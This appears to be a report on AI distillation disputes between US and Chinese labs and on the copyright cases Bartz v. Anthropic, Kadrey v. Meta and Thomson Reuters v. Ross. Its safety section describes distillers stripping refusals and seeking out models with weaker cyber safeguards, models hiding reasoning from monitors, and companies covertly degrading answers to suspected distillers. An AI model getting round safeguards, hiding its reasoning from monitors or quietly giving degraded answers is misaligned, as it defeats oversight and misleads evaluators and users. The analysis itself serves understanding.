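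There is also little public evidence for the charge about Anthropic's Fable model. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that he did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment. The agencies repeated the charge. Yet Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign describes traffic to Opus, a less powerful line of Claude models, and does not mention Fable.

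### The replies, and the charge of double standards

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, and Alibaba did not respond to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. Most of the replies came from the Chinese government. In April, its embassy in Washington spoke of "unjustified suppression" (quoted in SC Media). In July, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026).

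The ministry gave its fullest answer on 9 September, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Distillation is a common practice, but that does not address the fake accounts or stolen credit cards. The comparison with American companies is also weak, because many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow such use.

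Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that American firms were trying to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime and other companies of distillation.

The charge of double standards is stronger when authors make it. American developers built their models largely by copying what other people had written, mostly without asking, and they now forbid others to train on their models' outputs. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's own settlement over pirated books.

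Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation, typically through fraud. On this view, learning from text is fine, and the wrong is in how the distiller got access. Kratsios draws much the same line between covert copying and what he calls legitimate distillation. The position is coherent, and close to the line Judge Alsup drew between training and piracy in Anthropic's own case. By the same test, though, Anthropic was wrong to download the books.

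The definition also doesn't justify everything in the contracts. A clause against building competing models binds even customers who pay full price under their real names. If training is fair use, a novelist can't impose a similar restriction by printing "not for AI training" inside the cover, and developers have crawled many websites whose terms forbid scraping. Developers could reply that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while training a chatbot on a novel doesn't reduce the novel's sales. Authors dispute the claim about sales. In practice, developers have more control because they can keep a model on their own servers and set conditions on every answer, while authors lose that control once their books are on sale.

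### What Washington has done

In April 2026 the government began to act on the developers' behalf. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the executive branch to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, publish their names and consider sanctions. On 23 April Kratsios issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of such extraction campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments.

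No penalties have followed. The obvious one would be a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not listed any laboratory over distillation.

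The administration did blacklist an Alibaba unit in Singapore in November, but that case concerned restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Huizenga's bill had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A bipartisan bill that would direct federal officials to write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) appeared only in October.

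The bills bear on ownership because they tie the offence to the model owner's terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the definition in Huizenga's bill relies heavily on violations of such terms. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), introduced in August, treats training that follows the owner's terms as legitimate research, fundamentally distinct from extraction. Under both bills, a contract that a company can rewrite at any time would help determine which foreign laboratories the government may punish. American developers would gain something close to a property right in their outputs against Chinese rivals, although copyright gives them none. An American start-up that broke the same terms would still face only a contract dispute.

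### Effects on safety

Developers argue that distillation is unsafe because the distilled model picks up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible. A developer protects a model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly by running separate filters, called classifiers, on its inputs and outputs. The classifiers stay on the developer's servers, so a distilled model doesn't inherit them. It learns to refuse only if the distiller's data contain refusals, and someone collecting working code has good reason to delete those.

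Anthropic says its own research found that distillation from a frontier model could help the model being trained, the student, towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the exchanges had little to do with those subjects. It gave no figures, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Kratsios wrote in his memo that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International. But he conceded, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". How dangerous a student is therefore depends a good deal on its new developer's safety work, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot stop others from undoing that work.

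Safety filters can also protect outputs from rivals. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, and Anthropic says that its stronger cyber safeguards hampered the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. One company's filter is of limited use while a comparable model elsewhere has a weaker one.

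Covert distillation can also bring private data into training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept exchanges for training. It also says that Xiaomi replayed its users' past conversations through Claude, and that traffic from the three companies included names, email addresses and confidential company data. A model trained on this material may memorize some of it, and users may never learn that their words were used.

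Tougher enforcement will not necessarily solve this problem. In the earlier example of the 1,000 books, heavy damages worked because the developer could buy the books instead. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China at any price, on national security grounds, so a Chinese laboratory cannot switch to buying access lawfully. Higher risks may lead it to distil less, or to buy more logged conversations from resellers. Anthropic may still be right not to sell in China.

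Hiding a model's reasoning has mixed effects on safety. When OpenAI introduced o1, it cited monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. A company that shows the reasoning to customers will want to train it to look polite and acceptable, and a model trained that way may learn to leave out the thoughts a monitor most needs to see. Keeping the reasoning private lets the company avoid that training. This argument supports hiding raw reasoning from customers, but it doesn't require hiding it from outside auditors. Researchers who want to know whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour usually have to work from a summary that the developer's system produced.

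The dispute also affects independent researchers. Some train small models on a large model's outputs to study how bad habits pass from teacher to student, and a clause against competing models leaves them unsure whether a student model they release counts as a competitor. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudsters often posed as their members. The checks are reasonable, but they slow access for the people with the best reasons to want it.

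A larger risk comes from the three US agencies' advice that companies "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the collected data less useful. An outside evaluator who sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model's safety can look much like a distiller. The evaluator can complain if the company closes the account by mistake, but if the company quietly degrades the answers instead, the evaluator may publish a wrong measurement of the model and never find out.

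## Where training books come from (Bartz v. Anthropic)

In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco over how it had obtained their books. The case led to what the Authors Guild calls the first substantive decision on how fair use applies to generative AI, and then to a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known copyright recovery.

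### Seven million pirated books

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's book collection comes from the *Order on Fair Use*, which Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 23 June 2025. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. By the end of February, one of them, Ben Mann, had downloaded Books3, the pirated collection that Meta also used. That June he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), a site that gives away books without the copyright holders' permission. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from a similar source, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Mann sent colleagues the link with the comment "just in time!!!", according to *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026).

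LibGen and PiLiMi had many titles in common. Anthropic's engineers knew this and checked the overlap about a month before the PiLiMi download, according to the *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Judge Alsup also found that the company knew the books were pirated. It could have bought them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

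Anthropic wanted books because they teach a model to write well. Its staff looked for prose that "an editor would approve of", and executives hoped that books would keep Claude from learning what one document called "low quality internet speak". They also worried about model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on AI-written text. Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained without these books by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and electricity.

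Anthropic kept the files in a central library that hundreds of engineers could access, and engineers copied selections from it to train each model. It kept even the books it had decided never to train on. Its plan to "store everything forever" later hurt the company in court.

### The switch to buying

Anthropic's staff gradually became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, "for legal reasons". In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. That spring he sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon reached one with a publisher.

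Turvey's team bought printed books instead, often used and in batches of tens of thousands. Saueurs names Better World Books and the British company World of Books among the sellers. Contractors cut off the spines, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with machine-readable text, and Anthropic built its own catalogue of what it had bought. The company called this Project Panama. A planning document that the court unsealed in January 2026 included the line "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

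The switch began months before Bartz and the other plaintiffs sued, so their suit cannot have caused it. More likely, Anthropic's staff feared a lawsuit of this kind. But the company changed only how it got new books, and it kept the seven million pirated files.

### The ruling on training, scanning and piracy

Judge Alsup ruled separately on training, scanning and the pirated library, based on what Anthropic had done with each set of copies. He rejected Anthropic's argument that it had copied the books only to train models and that this purpose excused every copy.

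Alsup found that training was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors had argued that they could charge for training as they might for any other use. Alsup answered that readers have always learned from books, and that it would be unthinkable to make people pay each time they recall a book or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also argued that Anthropic did not strictly need their particular books. Alsup called this a stronger point, but held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and all sides agreed that a model needs billions of words.

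Alsup assumed for the ruling that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books. The evidence included an internal message that the models memorized "A LOT, like A LOT". The memorization did not change the result, because filters screened what the models sent to Claude's users, and the authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing passage. Alsup compared the filters to the limits on how much of a book Google Books shows a reader, and wrote that the case would be different if the outputs were infringing.

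Alsup allowed the scanning for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed book, replaced it with a scan, and given no copies to anyone outside the company. The authors would have liked to charge more for digital editions, but he held that copyright gives them no right to charge different prices for the same book in different formats. On this reasoning, destroying the printed books helped make the scanning lawful. If Anthropic had kept them, it would have had two copies of each book after paying for one, and its defence would have been weaker. Google's scanning of library books left the originals intact, but courts approved it because the scans served other purposes, such as search.

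Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. He quoted Anthropic's concession at the hearing: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". Buying a copy of a stolen book later did not cancel the liability, though it might affect the damages. He doubted that a developer could ever justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even if it trained on the book and deleted it at once. But he did not need to decide that, because Anthropic had kept everything. A developer that deletes its pirated files promptly can therefore argue that the holding does not cover it.

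### From six books to half a million

On the day of the ruling, Anthropic's potential liability to the named authors was small. Alsup listed six of their works as pirated, which would come to $900,000 at the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The potential damages rose on 17 July 2025, when he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The class covered far fewer books than Anthropic had downloaded. Many files were duplicates, including five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a registration with the Copyright Office, made either within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. Registration matters because US law ties statutory damages to it. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of files.

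Alsup left Books3 out of the class because its files were less complete and came with less information about titles and authors, so identifying the owners could have been too difficult, according to the law firm Benesch. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues, which made the books' owners easy to find. This rewards a developer for poor records, since owners can sue together more easily when there is a good list of what it took. But when Anthropic withheld evidence of which books it had trained on, Alsup held the gaps against it because the company had to prove fair use.

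Anthropic asked Alsup for permission to appeal his fair use ruling and asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review his certification of the class. Neither court had granted its request when the two sides signed settlement terms on 25 August 2025, 39 days after the certification. A jury trial was due to start on 1 December.

### What piracy cost and what buying cost

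The table shows what Anthropic would owe for the listed works at various rates, and what the same books might have cost to buy.

| Rate | Per book | For 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning, upper estimate | $50 | $24 million |
| Statutory minimum, innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Statutory minimum, ordinary | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,000 | $1.45 billion |
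| Statutory maximum, ordinary | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum, wilful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The figure of $50 per book is a rough ceiling, because the court papers don't disclose the total cost or the number of books scanned, according to the Turkish news site Harici. The *Washington Post* article *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan*, quoted by Price (2026), found that Anthropic had spent "tens of millions of dollars" on millions of books within about a year. If that means less than $100 million for at least two million books, each cost under $50. Some scanning costs may be extra.

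Downloading is almost free, so by the formula in the first section, a developer should buy a book whenever *p* × *L* exceeds the cost of buying it. If a listed book costs $50 to buy and a pirated copy could lead to a $3,000 payment in a settlement like this one, buying is cheaper when the chance of having to pay exceeds about 1.7%.

That makes the deterrent look stronger than it is, because Anthropic did not choose book by book. It took more than seven million files and paid for 482,460 works. Buying seven million books at $50 each would cost $350 million. If the liability is $1.5 billion, piracy is cheaper unless the chance of paying exceeds 23%. If the liability is the ordinary minimum of $362 million, the threshold is about 97%. If half the files were duplicates, both thresholds would halve but still be far above 1.7%. Most of the deterrence comes from the possibility of a wilfulness finding.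 A defendant facing a maximum of $72.4 billion has reason to pay $1.5 billion if it sees even a 2% chance of owing the maximum.

Piracy is also faster than scanning. The scanning contractor's proposal, quoted by Saueurs, was for 500,000 to two million books over six months. At the faster rate, seven million books would take 21 months. For a company a few weeks old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, that delay may have mattered more than the cost.

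Several authors objected that $3,000 was too little. In the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, 2026), the authors' lawyers replied by quoting Alsup's remark that damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" a book, since he had allowed Anthropic to buy a used copy for $1 and scan it. Those figures make sense as a measure of actual loss, but owners of registered books who won at trial could have chosen statutory damages instead, so $200 is a more realistic minimum. The lawyers' better argument was that the authors might have lost at trial or on appeal.

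Other objectors said the total was too small to deter companies of Anthropic's size. The $1.5 billion settlement is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's valuation, which Saueurs puts at $965 billion. The programmer Simon Willison thought the settlement could feel like a win for Anthropic, since $3,000 is far below the maximum.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). There were 350 valid, timely opt-outs, covering 1,802 works. The judge awarded the lawyers about $101.5 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work,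 according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors normally split that amount equally with their publishers if the publishers still hold the rights.

Besides the payment, the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with every copy made from them, and to confirm this in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep its scans. The deadline was 30 days after final judgment, or 19 August 2026, but Anthropic must keep anything it is legally required to preserve as evidence. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued Anthropic separately, so it may have to keep some of the files for those cases. The agreement does not mention trained models, though one objector had asked for the AI itself to be deleted.

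In return, the owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, including downloading, scanning and training, up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over its models' outputs, the kind of claim music publishers are making in a separate case against the company. The agreement is not a licence, and it does not cover later conduct or unlisted books. If Anthropic has trained a model on its scan of a listed novel since August 2025, the novelist can still sue. Anthropic would rely on Alsup's reasoning, which no appeals court has reviewed and which does not bind other judges. Aparna Sridhar, the company's deputy general counsel, said the 2025 ruling "remains intact".

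Anthropic also stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. This seems to contradict press reports that Anthropic used pirated books to train Claude (e.g., Associated Press, 2026). Alsup's ruling also refers to evidence that the company trained models on at least two selections from LibGen and four from PiLiMi. Anthropic's statement and the ruling can both be true if those models were never commercially released.

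The statement doesn't cover Books3, which Mann downloaded first. The authors' lawyers told the court that Anthropic had certified that it used no copies of "the pirated books" in any released model, a broader claim than the text they signed. The statement also doesn't rule out that a released model learned from text written by an unreleased model that had trained on LibGen. There is no evidence that this happened, but Suno's account of its v6 training data had the same gap.

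Three parties had filed appeals by early September. Two are law firms seeking a share of the fees, and their appeals need not delay the payments. The third is a class member who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books and to the size of the awards. Writer Beware reported that this appeal could delay the payments, perhaps substantially.

### Paying for the book but not for the training

The ruling disappointed many rights holders even though it condemned the piracy. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accused Alsup of glossing over the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Literary Hub wrote that Project Panama had exploited a "loophole", the rule that people can do largely what they like with books they buy. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could buy used books, even though authors earn nothing from their resale.

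If Anthropic pirated a listed novel, the author will get about $1,560 after an equal split with the publisher, but the author gets nothing if Anthropic only bought a used copy and trained Claude on it. All nine works in the suit by Bartz and the other plaintiffs fall into both groups, because Anthropic pirated them and later bought copies.

Alsup replied that authors have no right to be paid for training. He assumed that a market for training licences could develop and that Claude would help people write many more competing books, but he thought neither mattered because copyright does not protect authors from competition. He compared their complaint to objecting to schools that teach children to write well. Anthropic had also argued that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the licences were worth to it. Alsup said the evidence could support either side on this and assumed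 the authors were right.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the ruling. No pupil reads several million books and then writes for millions of customers, and the judge in Meta's case took the threat to authors' sales much more seriously. Alsup's argument about the sale itself is stronger. A secondhand buyer owes the author nothing, whatever the book is for, and a rule that charged AI companies extra would have to come from the law on training, not the law on buying books. If new writing becomes scarce, as in Yang and Zhang's model, buying used books will not help, because none of the money reaches people who are writing now.

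Alsup's ruling also gave developers little reason to license books. Turvey's talks with publishers had lapsed a year earlier, but after the ruling a developer in Anthropic's position could point to a federal judge's approval of buying and scanning print books, which cost under $50 a book and required no negotiation.

### What became safer

The case helped most with provenance, the question of where training books came from. The authors' lawyers say that Anthropic revealed its use of LibGen and PiLiMi only in 2025, just before the arguments over fair use and class certification. Without the suit, the public might never have learned of its use of either. Buying books also produces better records than downloading them, since each scan comes from a purchased copy and has an entry in Anthropic's own catalogue. But Anthropic began buying and scanning books before the suit, and kept this secret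 until the court unsealed the papers.

There is little evidence that other companies have changed how they obtain books. Britain's Publishers Association and the International Publishers Association told the court that the settlement sends a message that AI companies cannot build their businesses on pirated books. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft still face suits from authors making similar allegations, but those suits concern past copying. A developer starting today can avoid lawsuits more easily than Anthropic could in 2021, because it can follow a method that a judge has approved. It is not publicly known whether any developer has abandoned pirate libraries for that reason.

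The case did not make models memorize less. Alsup allowed training even assuming that the models had stored the authors' books almost word for word, and models can memorize scanned books as easily as pirated ones. But his reasoning gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep its output filters working, since the absence of infringing outputs supported his findings on several fair use factors.

The lawsuit increased outside scrutiny for a time. The authors' lawyers obtained more than two million pages of documents and questioned several of Anthropic's founders under oath. Anthropic also handed over a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, but took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still fighting over the spreadsheet when Alsup ruled. They settled four days before the deadline for gathering evidence, so no jury heard what was in the training data.

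## Whether to license training data (Kadrey v. Meta and Thomson Reuters v. Ross)

Anthropic paid for the books it scanned but not for permission to train on them, so its purchases will not protect it if a higher court rejects Judge Alsup's reasoning. A licence would still protect a developer, because the owner has agreed to the training in return for a fee. Developers therefore have to choose between paying for permission and relying on fair use, usually years before a court decides whether fair use applies.

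Meta and the legal search start-up Ross Intelligence both sought licences, failed to get them and copied the material anyway. Meta won on fair use in June 2025. Ross lost in a trial court in February 2025 and on appeal in September 2026, five years after it shut down.

### Why Meta stopped negotiating with publishers

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta in 2023 for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Meta's search for books in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from web pages, but Meta's staff especially valued books, whose consistent style and structure over hundreds of pages helps a model handle long texts. One employee wrote that it was "really important for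 us to get books data ASAP".

Meta first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. That was about 0.02% of $460 billion, the low end of Meta's forecast for what generative AI would earn over ten years. But Meta struggled to find anyone who could sell the rights. Authors, rather than publishers, generally hold the right to license a book for AI training, and no organisation sold these rights on behalf of many authors at once. Where a publisher did hold them, they covered only some regions. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one named a price.

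In October 2022 Meta staff downloaded LibGen to see whether its books were worth training on, planning to license those or similar works if they were. In the spring of 2023, with no licences signed, Meta decided to train on the pirated files after the question reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It dropped its negotiations once staff confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books certain publishers were offering, by which point a licence offered it little except legal safety.

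The authors' suit did not stop Meta from acquiring pirated books. About six months later, in early 2024, Meta downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries. At about the same time, Anthropic was hiring Tom Turvey to buy printed books, though nobody had yet sued it over books.

### What Llama would reproduce

Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, it could not count on an output filter. Instead, after the main training, it trained the models further not to repeat certain text, including copyrighted text. Meta called these measures mitigations.

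Experts for both sides then tried to make the models regurgitate the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to do this and never got more than 50 tokens, roughly two sentences, from any model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, and agreed that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. He compared it with Google Books, which a federal appeals court had approved even though a determined user could see scattered snippets adding up to 16% of a book.

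His finding covers only these authors' books. Researchers extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, so J. K. Rowling could have shown him quite different evidence. Either Meta's mitigations missed some books or they did not protect every version of the model.

The tests helped Meta on several fair use factors. They undercut the claim that Llama merely repackaged the books, and they made the amount Meta had copied seem less important because so little of it could reach a reader. A developer that wants to rely on fair use therefore has good reason to train its models not to regurgitate text, whether or not it also buys licences.

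### Why lost licence fees did not count

The plaintiffs in Kadrey argued mainly that Meta had deprived them of the licence fees they could have charged for training. Judge Chhabria held that this loss did not count, whether or not a market for such licences existed.

His reason was that the argument is circular. Suppose a critic quotes a poem in a review without paying. The poet can always say that the review deprived them of the fee the critic would otherwise have paid. The same is true of every defendant who relies on fair use. If the unpaid fee counted as market harm, every copyright owner would win the fourth factor, and fair use would protect very little. Courts therefore ignore lost fees for transformative uses.

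The rule makes sense for a critic, but it fits Meta's case less well, because Meta was ready to spend up to $100 million on these licences. The Copyright Office also includes lost licence fees among the harms that a court should weigh. Chhabria answered that copyright never gave authors control over this market, so they had no right to the fees even if someone was willing to pay.

### Market dilution

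Chhabria thought that a different kind of harm, market dilution, would often defeat fair use. Market dilution happens when a flood of new works harms existing ones by competing with them, even if none of the new works copies protected text. In his example, readers will probably still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but a model trained on many biographies could produce endless new ones that draw readers away from lesser-known authors, who would then have less reason to write.

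Meta objected that only infringing outputs should count. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other. Meta also cited older cases in which courts accepted the competition that resulted when video game companies copied a console's code to learn how to make compatible games. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the companies used only the functional parts of the code, whereas training on authors' expression makes Llama write better.

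Chhabria conceded that dilution had rarely mattered before, because one new work that resembles an old one takes few of its sales. But a language model can generate millions of such works. He gave the same reason for rejecting Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. In his view, copyright exists to preserve the incentive to write, and a technology can destroy that incentive even if its outputs don't copy a single sentence.

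Chhabria's version still requires a careful comparison of sales in a world where developers train on copyrighted books with sales in a world where they have AI but may not train on those books. Suppose a romance novelist would sell 10,000 copies if generative AI did not exist, 8,500 if models had trained only on books out of copyright, and 7,000 if they had trained on everything. The harm that counts is the difference between 8,500 and 7,000, or 1,500 copies, not the full 3,000. The comparison also assumes that all developers behave as Meta did. Otherwise no author could win, because removing one novel from a training set of millions of books changes almost nothing.

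### Why Meta still won

The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own request for judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred briefly to an expert's report about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Chhabria found that the report did not establish whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with Silverman's memoir or any other plaintiff's work, how many sales they took, or how much training on copyrighted books had contributed. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales just after the release of Llama 3.

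Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but it had offered some evidence and the authors had offered almost none. Because Chhabria considered the training highly transformative, the authors needed a decisive win on the fourth factor. They did not get one, so he had to rule for Meta. He wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments" and that in many circumstances unlicensed training would be illegal. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) classifies his discussion of dilution as dicta, meaning remarks that the result did not depend on. Other judges may follow or ignore it.

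Meta's victory applies only to the thirteen authors who sued. Meta had asked for a ruling before the court decided whether they could sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. That saved Meta the expense of fighting a class action first, but left every other author free to sue. The plaintiffs were also poorly placed to prove dilution because most were famous novelists, whose readers want a book by that particular author.

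Chhabria was also more lenient than Alsup about piracy. He held that the downloading was transformative because it had the same purpose as the training, whereas Alsup had judged the pirated library separately. Chhabria left room for a different result if a developer's downloads helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that.

Two days later he dismissed the claim that Meta had unlawfully removed copyright information from the books, because the copying was fair use, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reported. Another claim survived, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Meta had used BitTorrent, software that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while still downloading it. An engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading after each download finished, but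 apparently not during it. If Meta uploaded pieces of the plaintiffs' books to other users, it distributed them, and the fair use ruling did not address the separate right of distribution. Neither side had asked for judgment on that claim, and the evidence was incomplete.

### How Ross used Westlaw's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database in which lawyers search court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision, and link each one to the passage it summarises. The decisions belong to the public, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

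According to the Third Circuit, three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that let lawyers ask questions in ordinary English and answered with passages from about ten million public decisions. Ross needed examples of good and bad answers to train the model. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos.

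Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages from decisions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the passage they labelled great was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that LegalEase had copied 2,243 headnotes.

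Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the decisions to have their own copyright. The Third Circuit disagreed because the editors had to choose which points to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase each note so that it made sense alone. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to state the idea. The objection has some force for a headnote that closely follows a judge's wording, because there are few ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately, and protecting one of them makes the rule itself harder to reuse.

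### The fair use factors in the two cases

In 2023, Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, mostly refused to decide the case without a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Two of the fair use factors went to each side, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The table compares his findings with Chhabria's.

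| Factor | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross, trial court |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Meta: a general tool, highly transformative | For Thomson Reuters: a rival legal research tool |
| Nature of the work | For the authors: novels, memoirs and plays | For Ross: the headnotes were not very creative |
| Amount copied | For Meta: whole books, but users could not read them | For Ross: users never saw a headnote |
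| Effect on the market | For Meta: no real evidence of dilution | For Thomson Reuters: lost customers and a lost market for training data |

In both cases the side that won on purpose and market effect won overall.

The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never displayed them. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but found the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had used the training to build a product that did what Westlaw does. It had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched. The court concluded that Ross had hoped to compete directly and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. *Fair Use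 Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) concludes that the judges cared less about the model itself than about its purpose.

The court also noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it returned passages from existing decisions and created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other litigants to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately. Chatbot developers can argue that a tool which writes emails, code and poems is much more transformative than a search engine. Madigan (2026) takes the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, arguing that a generative model can produce new works that compete with its training data, which Ross's search engine could not do. Most books are also more creative than headnotes, so a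 chatbot developer starts with a weaker position on the second factor than Ross had.

### Whether there is a market for training data

Bibas, unlike Chhabria, counted the loss of a possible market for training data. He wrote that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes to train a search tool, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025).

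On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had proved there was a market for headnotes as AI training data by paying a third party, LegalEase, after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. According to Sterne Kessler, Ross replied that no such market existed because it was the only company that had ever used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters' evidence is weak because Ross paid LegalEase to write memos. The payment shows that labelled legal data are worth money, but it is little evidence of what the headnotes alone would sell for. A company that refuses to sell a licence also has not lost the fee for it, although it may well have lost subscribers.

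The two judges' positions can be reconciled. Chhabria disregarded lost licence fees when a use was transformative, and Bibas had found that Ross's use was not. A later court could follow both by first asking whether the AI product does the same job as the works it trained on, and counting lost licence fees only if it does. This test would be harder to apply to a product that does the same job only some of the time, such as a chatbot that answers legal questions and also writes poems.

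### What each ruling does to the choice

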